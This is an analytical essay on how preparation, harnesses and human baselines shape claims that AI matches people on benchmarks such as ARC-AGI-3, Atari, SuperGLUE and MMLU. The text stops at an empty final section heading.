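OpenAI disclosed the training, but a developer can also train a model on a test's format without saying so, or even without intending to. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or said which digit stood for which colour. The model still matched the digits to the right colours, so it must have seen ARC puzzles, or a good deal of discussion of them, during training.

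*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the solutions automatically. The developer then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. Eventually almost any private puzzle is close to one the model has practised, so it has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

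The colour codes are convincing evidence that Gemini's training data included the puzzle format, but they don't show whether its developers generated practice puzzles or how many points familiarity with the format added to its score. Most large collections of web text would include the published puzzles anyway, because researchers have discussed them online since 2019.

Comparing scores on public and private puzzles is one way to look for over-preparation. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that its designers tuned on the public puzzles. It scored 76.1 per cent on the public puzzles and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private ones, and the paper takes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The same solver scored 94.5 per cent on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, although its designers had used no ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in building it.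 These results suggest that the solver hadn't just memorised the public puzzles. But practice on millions of similar puzzles would raise both scores equally, so we would also expect a small gap from a model that knows the format thoroughly. The language models inside the solver may well have been trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, too.

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Better reasoning surely explains part of the rise in scores since 2025, but nobody outside the companies can say how much comes from practice.

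### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to move away from the familiar grids. It consists of small video games on a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less.

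Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a typical first-time human player takes by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking between actions is not penalised. The player learns something about the game from each action, so the number of actions is a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense.

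The foundation's original rules for its official leaderboard excluded two kinds of preparation. The first was building or training a system with knowledge of particular public games and then scoring it on those games. To show how little such a score can mean, the foundation released a harness that gets 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves. The second was preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training on similar games or by putting useful strategies into a harness. The foundation wanted to measure the model rather than the engineers' ingenuity. It compared a model taking the official test to a person walking into its testing centre without having heard of the games.

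Models therefore played without tools or a custom harness, with only a prompt that began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." On the semi-private games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2 per cent.

An experiment with harnesses had helped persuade the foundation. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses for the games while they could see only three, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set. A team at Duke University had written one that let a model run Python code to search the record of everything it had seen and done. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 rose from zero to 97.1 per cent, but its score on another game, BP35, stayed at zero.

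The foundation concluded that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the builders worked from, so TR87 may have been as unfamiliar to them as BP35. If the builders had not seen TR87, the harness's performance carried over very well to one new game and not at all to another. These results strongly suggest that harnesses help unevenly, but they give little support to the claim that harnesses help only on games their builders knew.

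The 97.1 per cent score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board and send valid moves, so its score of zero had another cause. The foundation thought that the model had lacked strategy and that the engineers had supplied it. But a searchable record of past moves looks more like memory than strategy.

### Two settings

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 raised the official record to 30.2 per cent in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, had scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's staff found the low score odd because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

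The foundation had already studied why models failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. This is a sensible way to find muddled thinking, but someone using it could easily blame the model for forgetting something that the harness had deleted.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says this is much of what happened. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model gradually lost its record of what it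 had tried.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and used compaction, which summarises the history when a conversation grows too long instead of cutting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

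Both of those scores are for the public games, so they can fairly be compared. The 7.8 per cent and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent are for the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3 per cent with 30.2 per cent, although the two scores come from different games and different harnesses. There is no simple way to correct for the difference in games, because the foundation's April paper describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones, while its later testing policy describes them as harder.

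OpenAI had an interest in the result, and it published no separate scores for the two changes. Still, the explanation is plausible, because neither setting gives the model information about the games or changes its weights. The settings could hardly have supplied the ability to play, so the official score had understated that ability.

Chollet mostly accepted the point. He said harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but general settings were fair if the provider offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. Different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

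### One model, two scores

The foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. It called the minimal interface the Standard harness. This is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

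| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

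Most people quoted 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but these figures come from different reasoning levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points (at max) to 80 points (at low).

With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly meant a higher score, though Astra did better with none than with a little. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, Astra had little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so the gain in that setting probably came mainly from a better record of the game.

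The adapter was cheaper at every effort level. At high effort it cost about $340 a game, assuming the set still had 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. In a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation said that Astra had surpassed human action efficiency on the test, but that it was not claiming the model was artificial general intelligence.

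Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW did too, then corrected the comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. An eightfold rise between two models released two months apart is remarkable, but Astra's score was still more than a third short of the maximum.

The foundation now labels the harness when it reports results. But its summary table still has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 that doesn't name the harness, so Astra's adapter score appears alongside Sol's Standard one. By 20 November the column listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5.

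Scores with the Standard harness were lower and much further apart. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December, gives 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 therefore leads instead of GPT-6.2, which is first in the summary table. Argon is almost level with Fable in that table but 31 points behind it with the Standard harness.

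### Equal treatment

The foundation has good reasons for keeping the Standard harness. When every model has the same minimal interface, no company can raise its score by building better software around its model, and the test reveals weaknesses that such software would hide. If Argon loses half its score when it has to choose its own notes, a customer planning to use it without such software would want to know. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That seems reasonable, since a person with a bad memory and a notebook can still learn a simple game.

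But the same interface can affect two models very differently. OpenAI trained its models to rely on reasoning that stays in the conversation, and the Standard harness removes that reasoning. A model trained to write everything down would lose much less. The Decoder reports a related complaint that the foundation may have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of connection, which lacked features that Anthropic's connection already had. Scores on the Standard harness may therefore partly reflect how closely a model's training matched the harness.

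The foundation's policy is to give all test-takers, human or AI, exactly the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information. Human players kept their memories from one move to the next. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is not following the same procedure in the ways that matter for learning a game, even if it has the same board and buttons. The Provider Adapter therefore seems the fairer of the two for comparing models with people. The match is still imperfect, because a model's stored conversation is far more exact than human memory and the players had no scratch pad.

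The foundation was stricter about code. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. On a maze game, it built a route-finder, a combat solver and a tool to predict the guards' movements. The foundation treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had nothing similar.

### Settings and harnesses

Chollet's rule, which permits general settings but not custom harnesses, works well in clear cases. Preserved reasoning and compaction count as general settings because they contain no information about the games, any customer can switch them on, and they were already in use for other work. The harness that replays human moves counts as custom.

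Some harnesses are hard to classify. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that AVO, an agent system it describes as general-purpose, had raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 per cent to 100 per cent. The two figures probably don't cover the same games, because the 30 per cent is the foundation's semi-private score and outside teams can normally run only the public games. If NVIDIA's description is right, AVO contains no knowledge of the benchmark, which should make it acceptable. But Anthropic doesn't offer it to customers. If Anthropic built the same software into its service, Opus 5 would then be allowed to use it, even though the model, the software and the games were unchanged.

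The foundation foresaw this in its April paper, which gives the example of step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders first drew it out of GPT-3 through the prompt, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expected the best harness ideas to go the same way, and it admitted that models might already be using tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them. The Duke harness may be going that way. Alexis Fox, one of its builders, and her co-authors won first place in the foundation's 2026 paper contest for letting a model use code to search a complete record of its play. Harnesses that models write for themselves make the model and the harness even harder to separate, although so far they are unreliable. Their scores in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) ranged from zero to nearly perfect.

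Applying Chollet's wording also requires knowing whether a setting was "developed for" the benchmark. Outsiders can't check a developer's intentions, but they can test whether the setting helps on other tasks. If keeping a model's reasoning improves its coding and Pokémon play about as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score, the inventor's purpose hardly matters. Software that helps only on ARC-AGI-3 is preparation for that benchmark, regardless of who sells it.

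A more serious weakness is that the line covers software but not training. A company could generate a million small games that come without instructions, train its next model on them, and submit that model through the Standard harness with no tools or special settings. This would break no rule that a tester can enforce. The foundation suspects this kind of training happened with the earlier puzzles. In its original rules for ARC-AGI-3, it calls the practice a form of overfitting but promises only to discount it "to the extent possible".

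The foundation's main safeguard is to test commercial models only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers is under pressure to make its models good at everything. This may deter a start-up from building a model that can only solve ARC puzzles. But a large company can add puzzle games to its training data without making the model worse at anything else, and it has a reason to do so because a record score is good publicity.

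The competition shows how much preparation can achieve when the rules allow it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open Chinese model, which was cut down for the ARC-AGI-3 contest to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents test guesses about a game in short bursts and write confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code into files. For one of the entries in each contest, Frieder also used reinforcement learning on records of the system's earlier play. The best entry scored 75.6 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.6 per cent, by Faisal's account. A year earlier, the best entry in a preview contest, also from Tufa Labs, scored 12.6 per cent on three hidden games. The contests and the official leaderboard all use different games, so none of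 these scores can be compared directly with Fable's 81.2. Frieder attributes the result to many design, training and inference choices together, and people made most of those choices for this test.

On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in 2026, and the winner reached 91.3. The foundation is now retiring that contest and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing something new. Replacing the test is the only defence that also works against hidden training, since nobody can practise for a format that doesn't exist yet. It works only until the first examples are public, because developers can then generate more of them to train on.

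## How much preparation should the humans have?

A new test format is equally unfamiliar to models and people only until someone practises for it. After that, researchers also have to decide how much preparation to allow the people. They choose what people read beforehand, how much they practise, whether they are told when they are wrong, how much they are paid, which tools they may use, and whether they are novices or professionals. Any of these choices can change the human score, and therefore whether the model appears to have exceeded it.

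*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) shows the danger of guessing how people would perform. Researchers had found that models often did well even when the instructions were irrelevant or misleading, and took this as a sign that models do not read instructions as people do. But when people were given the same instructions, they also ignored the irrelevant ones and did the obvious task. They did follow the misleading ones, which models often didn't, so the supposed difference was real only for misleading instructions.

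Familiarity with how a test is marked also matters. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The participants used sliders instead of choosing an option, which may explain some of the mismatch. But they also saw no labelled examples, from which a fine-tuned model can learn how the test's creators tend to label things.

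The choice of questions can also raise the human score. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), four people tried each of 315 short questions with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. They got 80.3 per cent right. The designers removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, then cut the set further to 136. The same people had got 90.8 per cent right on those. A new group would probably score a little lower, because some questions will have been kept only because of lucky answers.

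### What studies report

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. Where a baseline exists, readers often can't tell what the people were allowed. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests of image understanding. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

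In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. They also wrote a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to report how many participants they had, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources the participants had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Meeting these modest requests would settle many arguments about whether a comparison was fair.

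### Forty practice trials against none

The clearest case of unequal preparation comes from a study of grammar. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red," where "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". They checked whether models gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Eight models were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together, but fell below chance when three words such as "near the cabinet" separated them. People also made mistakes, but they did better than the models on the longer sentences. The researchers concluded that models could not handle nesting as people do.

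However, the people read instructions and began each session with 40 practice trials, which covered every type of sentence in the study but used different vocabulary. They also learned whether each answer was right. The models received only the beginning of each test sentence, with nothing to indicate what kind of text it was.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, tried to correct this imbalance in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, first released in 2022. He gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, up to eight correct nested sentences before each test item, far less material than the people had received. Chinchilla still had trouble with the hardest sentences without these examples, but with them it made fewer errors than the people had and could also handle sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

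Lampinen then reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance when they first encountered the hardest sentences. So the original study had compared people who had practiced with models that had not, and the apparent human advantage could have come from the practice.

The demonstrations probably indicated what sort of text would follow, rather than teaching Chinchilla the grammar. Eight sentences seem too few to teach it, particularly as the benefit extended to deeper nesting. Instructions do the same for people, who arrive at a laboratory knowing that they are about to take a test. The comparison still wasn't exact, because the human participants saw the words one at a time and couldn't look back, while the model had the whole beginning of the sentence available. That difference favours the model, so the results are better evidence that models can handle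 nesting than that they handle it better than people.

One could also match the two sides by giving neither any practice. People and models would then probably both fail on the hardest sentences, and a researcher might conclude that neither can process them. *Language Models as Models of Language* argues that human mistakes under matched conditions may need to count if they reflect a real limit on people's competence. Giving people practice helps to show whether their mistakes reflect such a limit.

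### Two hours of Atari

In grammar the people had more preparation. In the best-known comparison on video games, the machine had far more. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about a program called DQN that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. For the human baseline, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played with the sound off. The researchers put the results on a common scale:

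normalised score = 100 × (machine − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches the tester. DQN scored above 75 on 29 of the 49 games, a level the researchers called comparable to the tester's.

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so this is about 926 hours, or 39 days, of continuous play. The tester practiced for two hours, or 432,000 frames, so DQN had about 460 times as much practice.

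Brenden Lake and colleagues emphasized this gap in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). Their main example was *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Even after all that practice, DQN scored less than a tenth of the tester's score. They also noted that a person who has learned the game can immediately switch to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or getting as close as possible to 300 points, while DQN would have to train again. They thought "human-level" described the scores on some games but gave little information about how the machine had learned or what else it could do with its learning.

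In response to the criticism about practice, later researchers limited agents to 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play, on a set of 26 games. In 2021 EfficientZero, an agent that learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses those predictions to plan, reached a median score slightly above the human level under this limit. Its average was nearly twice the human level because it did extremely well on a few games, but it was still behind on many others. Nobody could attribute these results to 39 days of practice, which answers the objection about the amount of play, at least on these games. The objection that a person brings years of other experience to the first minute of *Frostbite* is harder to answer.

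### Most testers fall short of the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

ARC Prize tried to avoid practice altogether when it collected the human data for ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public (the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives 486) who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, and nobody told them the study had anything to do with AI.

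About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and revised or dropped the others. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games refers to this standard, not to what a typical person can do. On the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

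The reference score is also stricter than the 100 per cent figure suggests. People's play can be scored like the models', by squaring the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the player's own. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline for each level comes from the middle person among those who completed it, or from the one in third place if four people did. A level that the player doesn't complete scores zero, and no level can score more than 115 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so level two counts twice as much as level one, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

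Here are four players on an invented game with five levels and a baseline of ten actions for each:

| Player | What happens | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Completes every level in 10 actions | 100% |
| Ben | Completes every level in 15 actions | 44% |
| Cleo | Needs 10 actions on each of the first three levels, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Dev | Needs 5 actions on each of the first four levels, then gets stuck | 67% |

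Ben solves the whole game and scores less than 50 per cent. Cleo plays exactly at the baseline until the fourth level and scores even lower. OpenAI estimates from the official recordings that the average human tester scores 48 per cent. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 estimated 40 to 80 per cent from the published graphs.

The average tester scores 48 per cent against a baseline set by the median player, partly because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level and the average includes them. Squaring also puts slow players further below 100 per cent than it puts fast players above it. If one person needs half the baseline number of actions on a level and another needs twice the baseline, they score 115 and 25 per cent, which averages 70.

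The baseline used to be the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it because one lucky choice early in a level could set a target nobody else could reach. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 per cent at the same time, and together the two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

The 48 per cent is an average over many people, who each got through only about nine games in a session, rather than one person's result on all 25 public games. It may also underestimate what people could do. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although the testers didn't ask anyone to stop before 20. The pay may have encouraged people to give up early. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong post about the previous test, notes that people who have a fixed time and earn $5 per solution make the most money by abandoning hard puzzles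 quickly. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people it saw rushing through the ARC-AGI-3 games, but others may have given up early less obviously.

That post found a similar gap on ARC-AGI-2. The leaderboard listed humans at 100 per cent, while the average tester had solved at most about 53 per cent of the semi-private puzzles. The 98 per cent listed for ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, was the score of one real person who had tried all the puzzles.

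momom2 called the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for models "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked a measure that would give a striking result. This goes too far. ARC Prize published its formula and its reason for squaring, which was to separate nearly human play from play that is clearly worse. Models that scored under 1 per cent in March 2026 were also a long way below 48. But the choice matters more as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent on the public games in July was about ten points below the average tester, and anyone who took "human level" to mean 100 would have thought it was 62 points below.

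### Contractors and maintainers

Testing beginners makes sense for unfamiliar games, but people are rarely beginners at work, and what they know about their own workplace can matter more than general skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how long software tasks take people. It timed the maintainers of its own code as they fixed five real problems in it, then gave the same problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long.

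METR rates AI models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time, so a model's rating depends on whose time METR uses. If a maintainer fixes a problem in 20 minutes, the same problem would take between 100 minutes and six hours at the contractors' pace. A model that solves it could be credited with a 20-minute task or with one up to six hours long.

When METR used the contractors' times, the AI agents did about as well on the five problems as it expected from its other tests. This is plausible, because an agent opening an unfamiliar program is in much the same position as a contractor on the first day. But five problems are too few to establish this, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which are now old models.

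Which group is the right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to hire a contractor or use an agent for a one-off repair should look at the contractors' time. If it is considering replacing its maintainers, a comparison with contractors would make the agent look far too good. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), another METR study, used developers who knew the code well. They had worked on their own projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 changes to them. They would be a very demanding baseline for an agent seeing the code for the first time.

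### Does evolution count as pre-training?

A maintainer's advantage comes from a few years of working on one program. Every human participant, maintainer or not, also has a lifetime of learning and a brain shaped by evolution. DQN began with random weights, so it had to learn even to detect objects from the pixels.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game. They redrew a simple game so that things such as ladders and enemies no longer looked familiar, but kept the rules the same. Players took about two minutes to finish the original and could take more than twenty to finish a redrawn version. People finished the original quickly partly because they already knew most of what it required.

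The argument for counting evolution and childhood as preparation is that they give people knowledge before the first practice trial that a machine has to acquire during practice. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to test design. It adapts tests from animal research, such as finding food in a maze, for AI agents in a simulated arena. Animals arrive already able to get round obstacles and push things, but researchers can't assume that agents can. Beyret and colleagues therefore gave agents a playground in which to learn these abilities and kept the tests themselves secret. For a rat, practice on similar mazes would spoil the experiment, because the researcher wants to see what the rat does on its first encounter. The agents got more preparation than the animals so that both would start the test from roughly the same place.

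There are good arguments against counting evolution as part of a person's preparation. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so it can't contain anything like the facts in a language model's training data. Even if we count a person's own experience, people learn language from far less data than models do. By about age 13 a child has heard or read something like 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Evolution also didn't prepare anybody for a particular test. Pre-training isn't task-specific adaptation for the same reason, so it would be inconsistent to count evolution as adaptation.

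The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks. Evolution went through an enormous number of bodies and brains to arrive at those 750 megabytes, and their size doesn't measure how much experience went into finding them. But engineers also tried and discarded thousands of designs before settling on the ones now in use, and nobody counts those experiments as part of a model's training data.

I think an evaluator can leave out both evolution and pre-training when comparing what a person and a machine can each do today. Leaving them out is misleading when comparing how fast each learns, but nobody knows how many training examples a million years of natural selection is worth. Chollet's solution was to use tasks that depend on only a few basic ideas that people acquire very early and that a developer can also give to a machine. The ARC-AGI-3 games therefore contain no letters, numbers or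 conventions such as green for "go". This reduces the difference in preparation but doesn't eliminate it, since anyone who has played video games will expect the keys to move something and the later levels to be harder.

Schooling includes both general preparation, such as learning to read, which helps with almost everything, and preparation for a single test, such as a course of past papers for a professional exam. The second kind is the human equivalent of training an AI on the test task, and a fair comparison should count it for both humans and AI.

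### Four ways to match the two sides

The simplest rule is to give both sides the same information. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving everyone the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, and testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This rule is easy to apply and check, but the same information may be much easier for one side to use. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a person sees a coloured picture in which shapes stand out at once, while OpenAI's models received each screen as text. Lampinen's results also show that instructions that are clear to a person may not be enough for a model to identify what kind of task it faces.

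Giving people and machines equal practice suits questions about learning, and the two-hour Atari limit is a good example. But it is hard to decide what to measure, because an agent can store its two hours of play and train on the same frames repeatedly, and so study much more than a person who saw the same number of frames. The result also depends on when practice stops. If a person learns a game quickly and then levels off, while a machine improves slowly for weeks, the person wins after two hours but the machine may win after 900.

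An employer may prefer to compare people and machines at the same cost, but the result depends on what counts as the human's cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 a game, more than 25 times the human testers' basic pay. ARC Prize also priced the energy that the testers' brains used as if it were electricity, which came to about 0.067 cents a game. Astra's run cost about half a million times as much. Pay is the more sensible figure for an employer. Neither comparison includes the cost of raising and educating a person, or of pre-training a model. Prices also change quickly, so a system that loses at equal cost this year might win next year without getting better at the task.

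The last rule is to compare the best human experts, after as much preparation as they like, with a machine that has the best harness anyone can build. This is the right comparison for a claim that machines have overtaken all people at something. It can also show that such a claim is wrong. When Marin Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the professional tester's Atari scores with human world records in 2019, the leading agents of the time fell far short on most games.

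But comparing the best human with the best AI sets no natural limit on preparation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that a persistent player can eventually find the shortest path through a game. A program that replays those moves can match that player, but the tie would not measure how well either of them learns. It can also be unclear who the best human is. ARC Prize keeps a "best first-run playthrough" for each game, which combines the fewest actions any tester needed on each level, so different levels may come from different people. That would be a fair comparison for a model that may keep its best result from several attempts at each level, but a model that gets one attempt should be compared with one person.

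## How have the rules changed claims that AI matched people?

When companies announce that AI has matched people, they usually compare two scores, and readers have to search for how much preparation went into each. Since 2021, companies have made such claims about reading tests, professional exams, olympiad mathematics, conversation and a children's video game. In most of these cases, the system would have fallen short if less task-specific adaptation had been allowed. In several, a more general system later succeeded with much less adaptation.

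### Reading tests and children's puzzles

Alex Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, in 2019. In one test, the test-taker answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. In another, they decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had scored 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8.

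Microsoft's engineers had fine-tuned DeBERTa on each test's training examples, which ranged from 250 to about 100,000 per test. In 2020, OpenAI had given GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large, only 32 demonstrations per test. GPT-3 scored 71.8 overall and did no better than chance on the test about word meanings.

The people's preparation was much closer to GPT-3's than to DeBERTa's. For half of the tests, Wang and colleagues hired crowd workers, who practised briefly on examples with the answers available before starting. GPT-3, with roughly as much preparation as the people, trailed them by 18 points, while DeBERTa, with far more, led by half a point. DeBERTa's developers wrote that people are extremely good at taking on a new task with few or no demonstrations, and that their model was nowhere near human-level intelligence in that sense.

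Developers of general models had mostly stopped reporting SuperGLUE scores by the time those models could plausibly reach 89.8 without fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell when one first did. Testing a current model wouldn't help much, because its training data probably includes many of the published questions.

In *Are Deep Neural Networks SMARTer than Second Graders?* (2022), Anoop Cherian and colleagues took 101 picture puzzles from a mathematics competition for children aged six to eight. For each puzzle, they wrote a program that produced about 2,000 variants with different pictures and numbers but the same method of solution. Networks trained on these variants did reasonably well on new variants of the same puzzles, but no better than guessing on puzzles left out of the training entirely. The second result is the one to compare with children's, because children in the competition meet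 each puzzle once and have seen no variants of it.

The researchers also tried ChatGPT on some of the puzzles, without training it on them. Its reasoning was often convincing, but many of its answers were wrong. That test was several generations of models ago, so it is weak evidence of what a general model could do with the puzzles today.

### Thirty-two answers to each question

The MMLU exam has questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it said the model was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, with 90.0 per cent against 89.8. (The human figure happens to be the same as SuperGLUE's.)

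Gemini Ultra generated 32 answers to each question, with step-by-step reasoning. If enough of them agreed, the software submitted the most common one. Otherwise it submitted the model's single most likely answer. Google's researchers set the required level of agreement using a separate set of MMLU questions. With the more usual five demonstrations and one answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent, below both the experts and GPT-4, which scored 86.4. GPT-4 rose only to 87.3 with the 32-answer method, so which company was ahead also depended on the method used.

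The number of answers mattered less than the rule for using them. Taking a plain majority vote over 32 answers, instead of using a single answer, raised Gemini Ultra's score only from 84 to 85 per cent. The other five points came from a rule for when to use the majority answer, which Google had tuned for MMLU.

The human side of the comparison is even weaker, because no group of experts ever sat the exam. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created it, used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams that some of the questions came from, and made an educated guess for the other subjects. The people who earned those scores had studied for their exams, often for years. Since the human figure is partly guesswork, a lead of 0.2 points is no evidence that Gemini Ultra had outperformed the experts.

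The dispute soon stopped mattering, because in September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 had scored 92.3 per cent on MMLU with one answer per question, although o1's built-in reasoning also uses extra computation. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated the same year that about 6.5 per cent of MMLU questions contain errors. At scores this high, much of the difference between models may come from how they respond to faulty questions.

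### Three days, then nine hours

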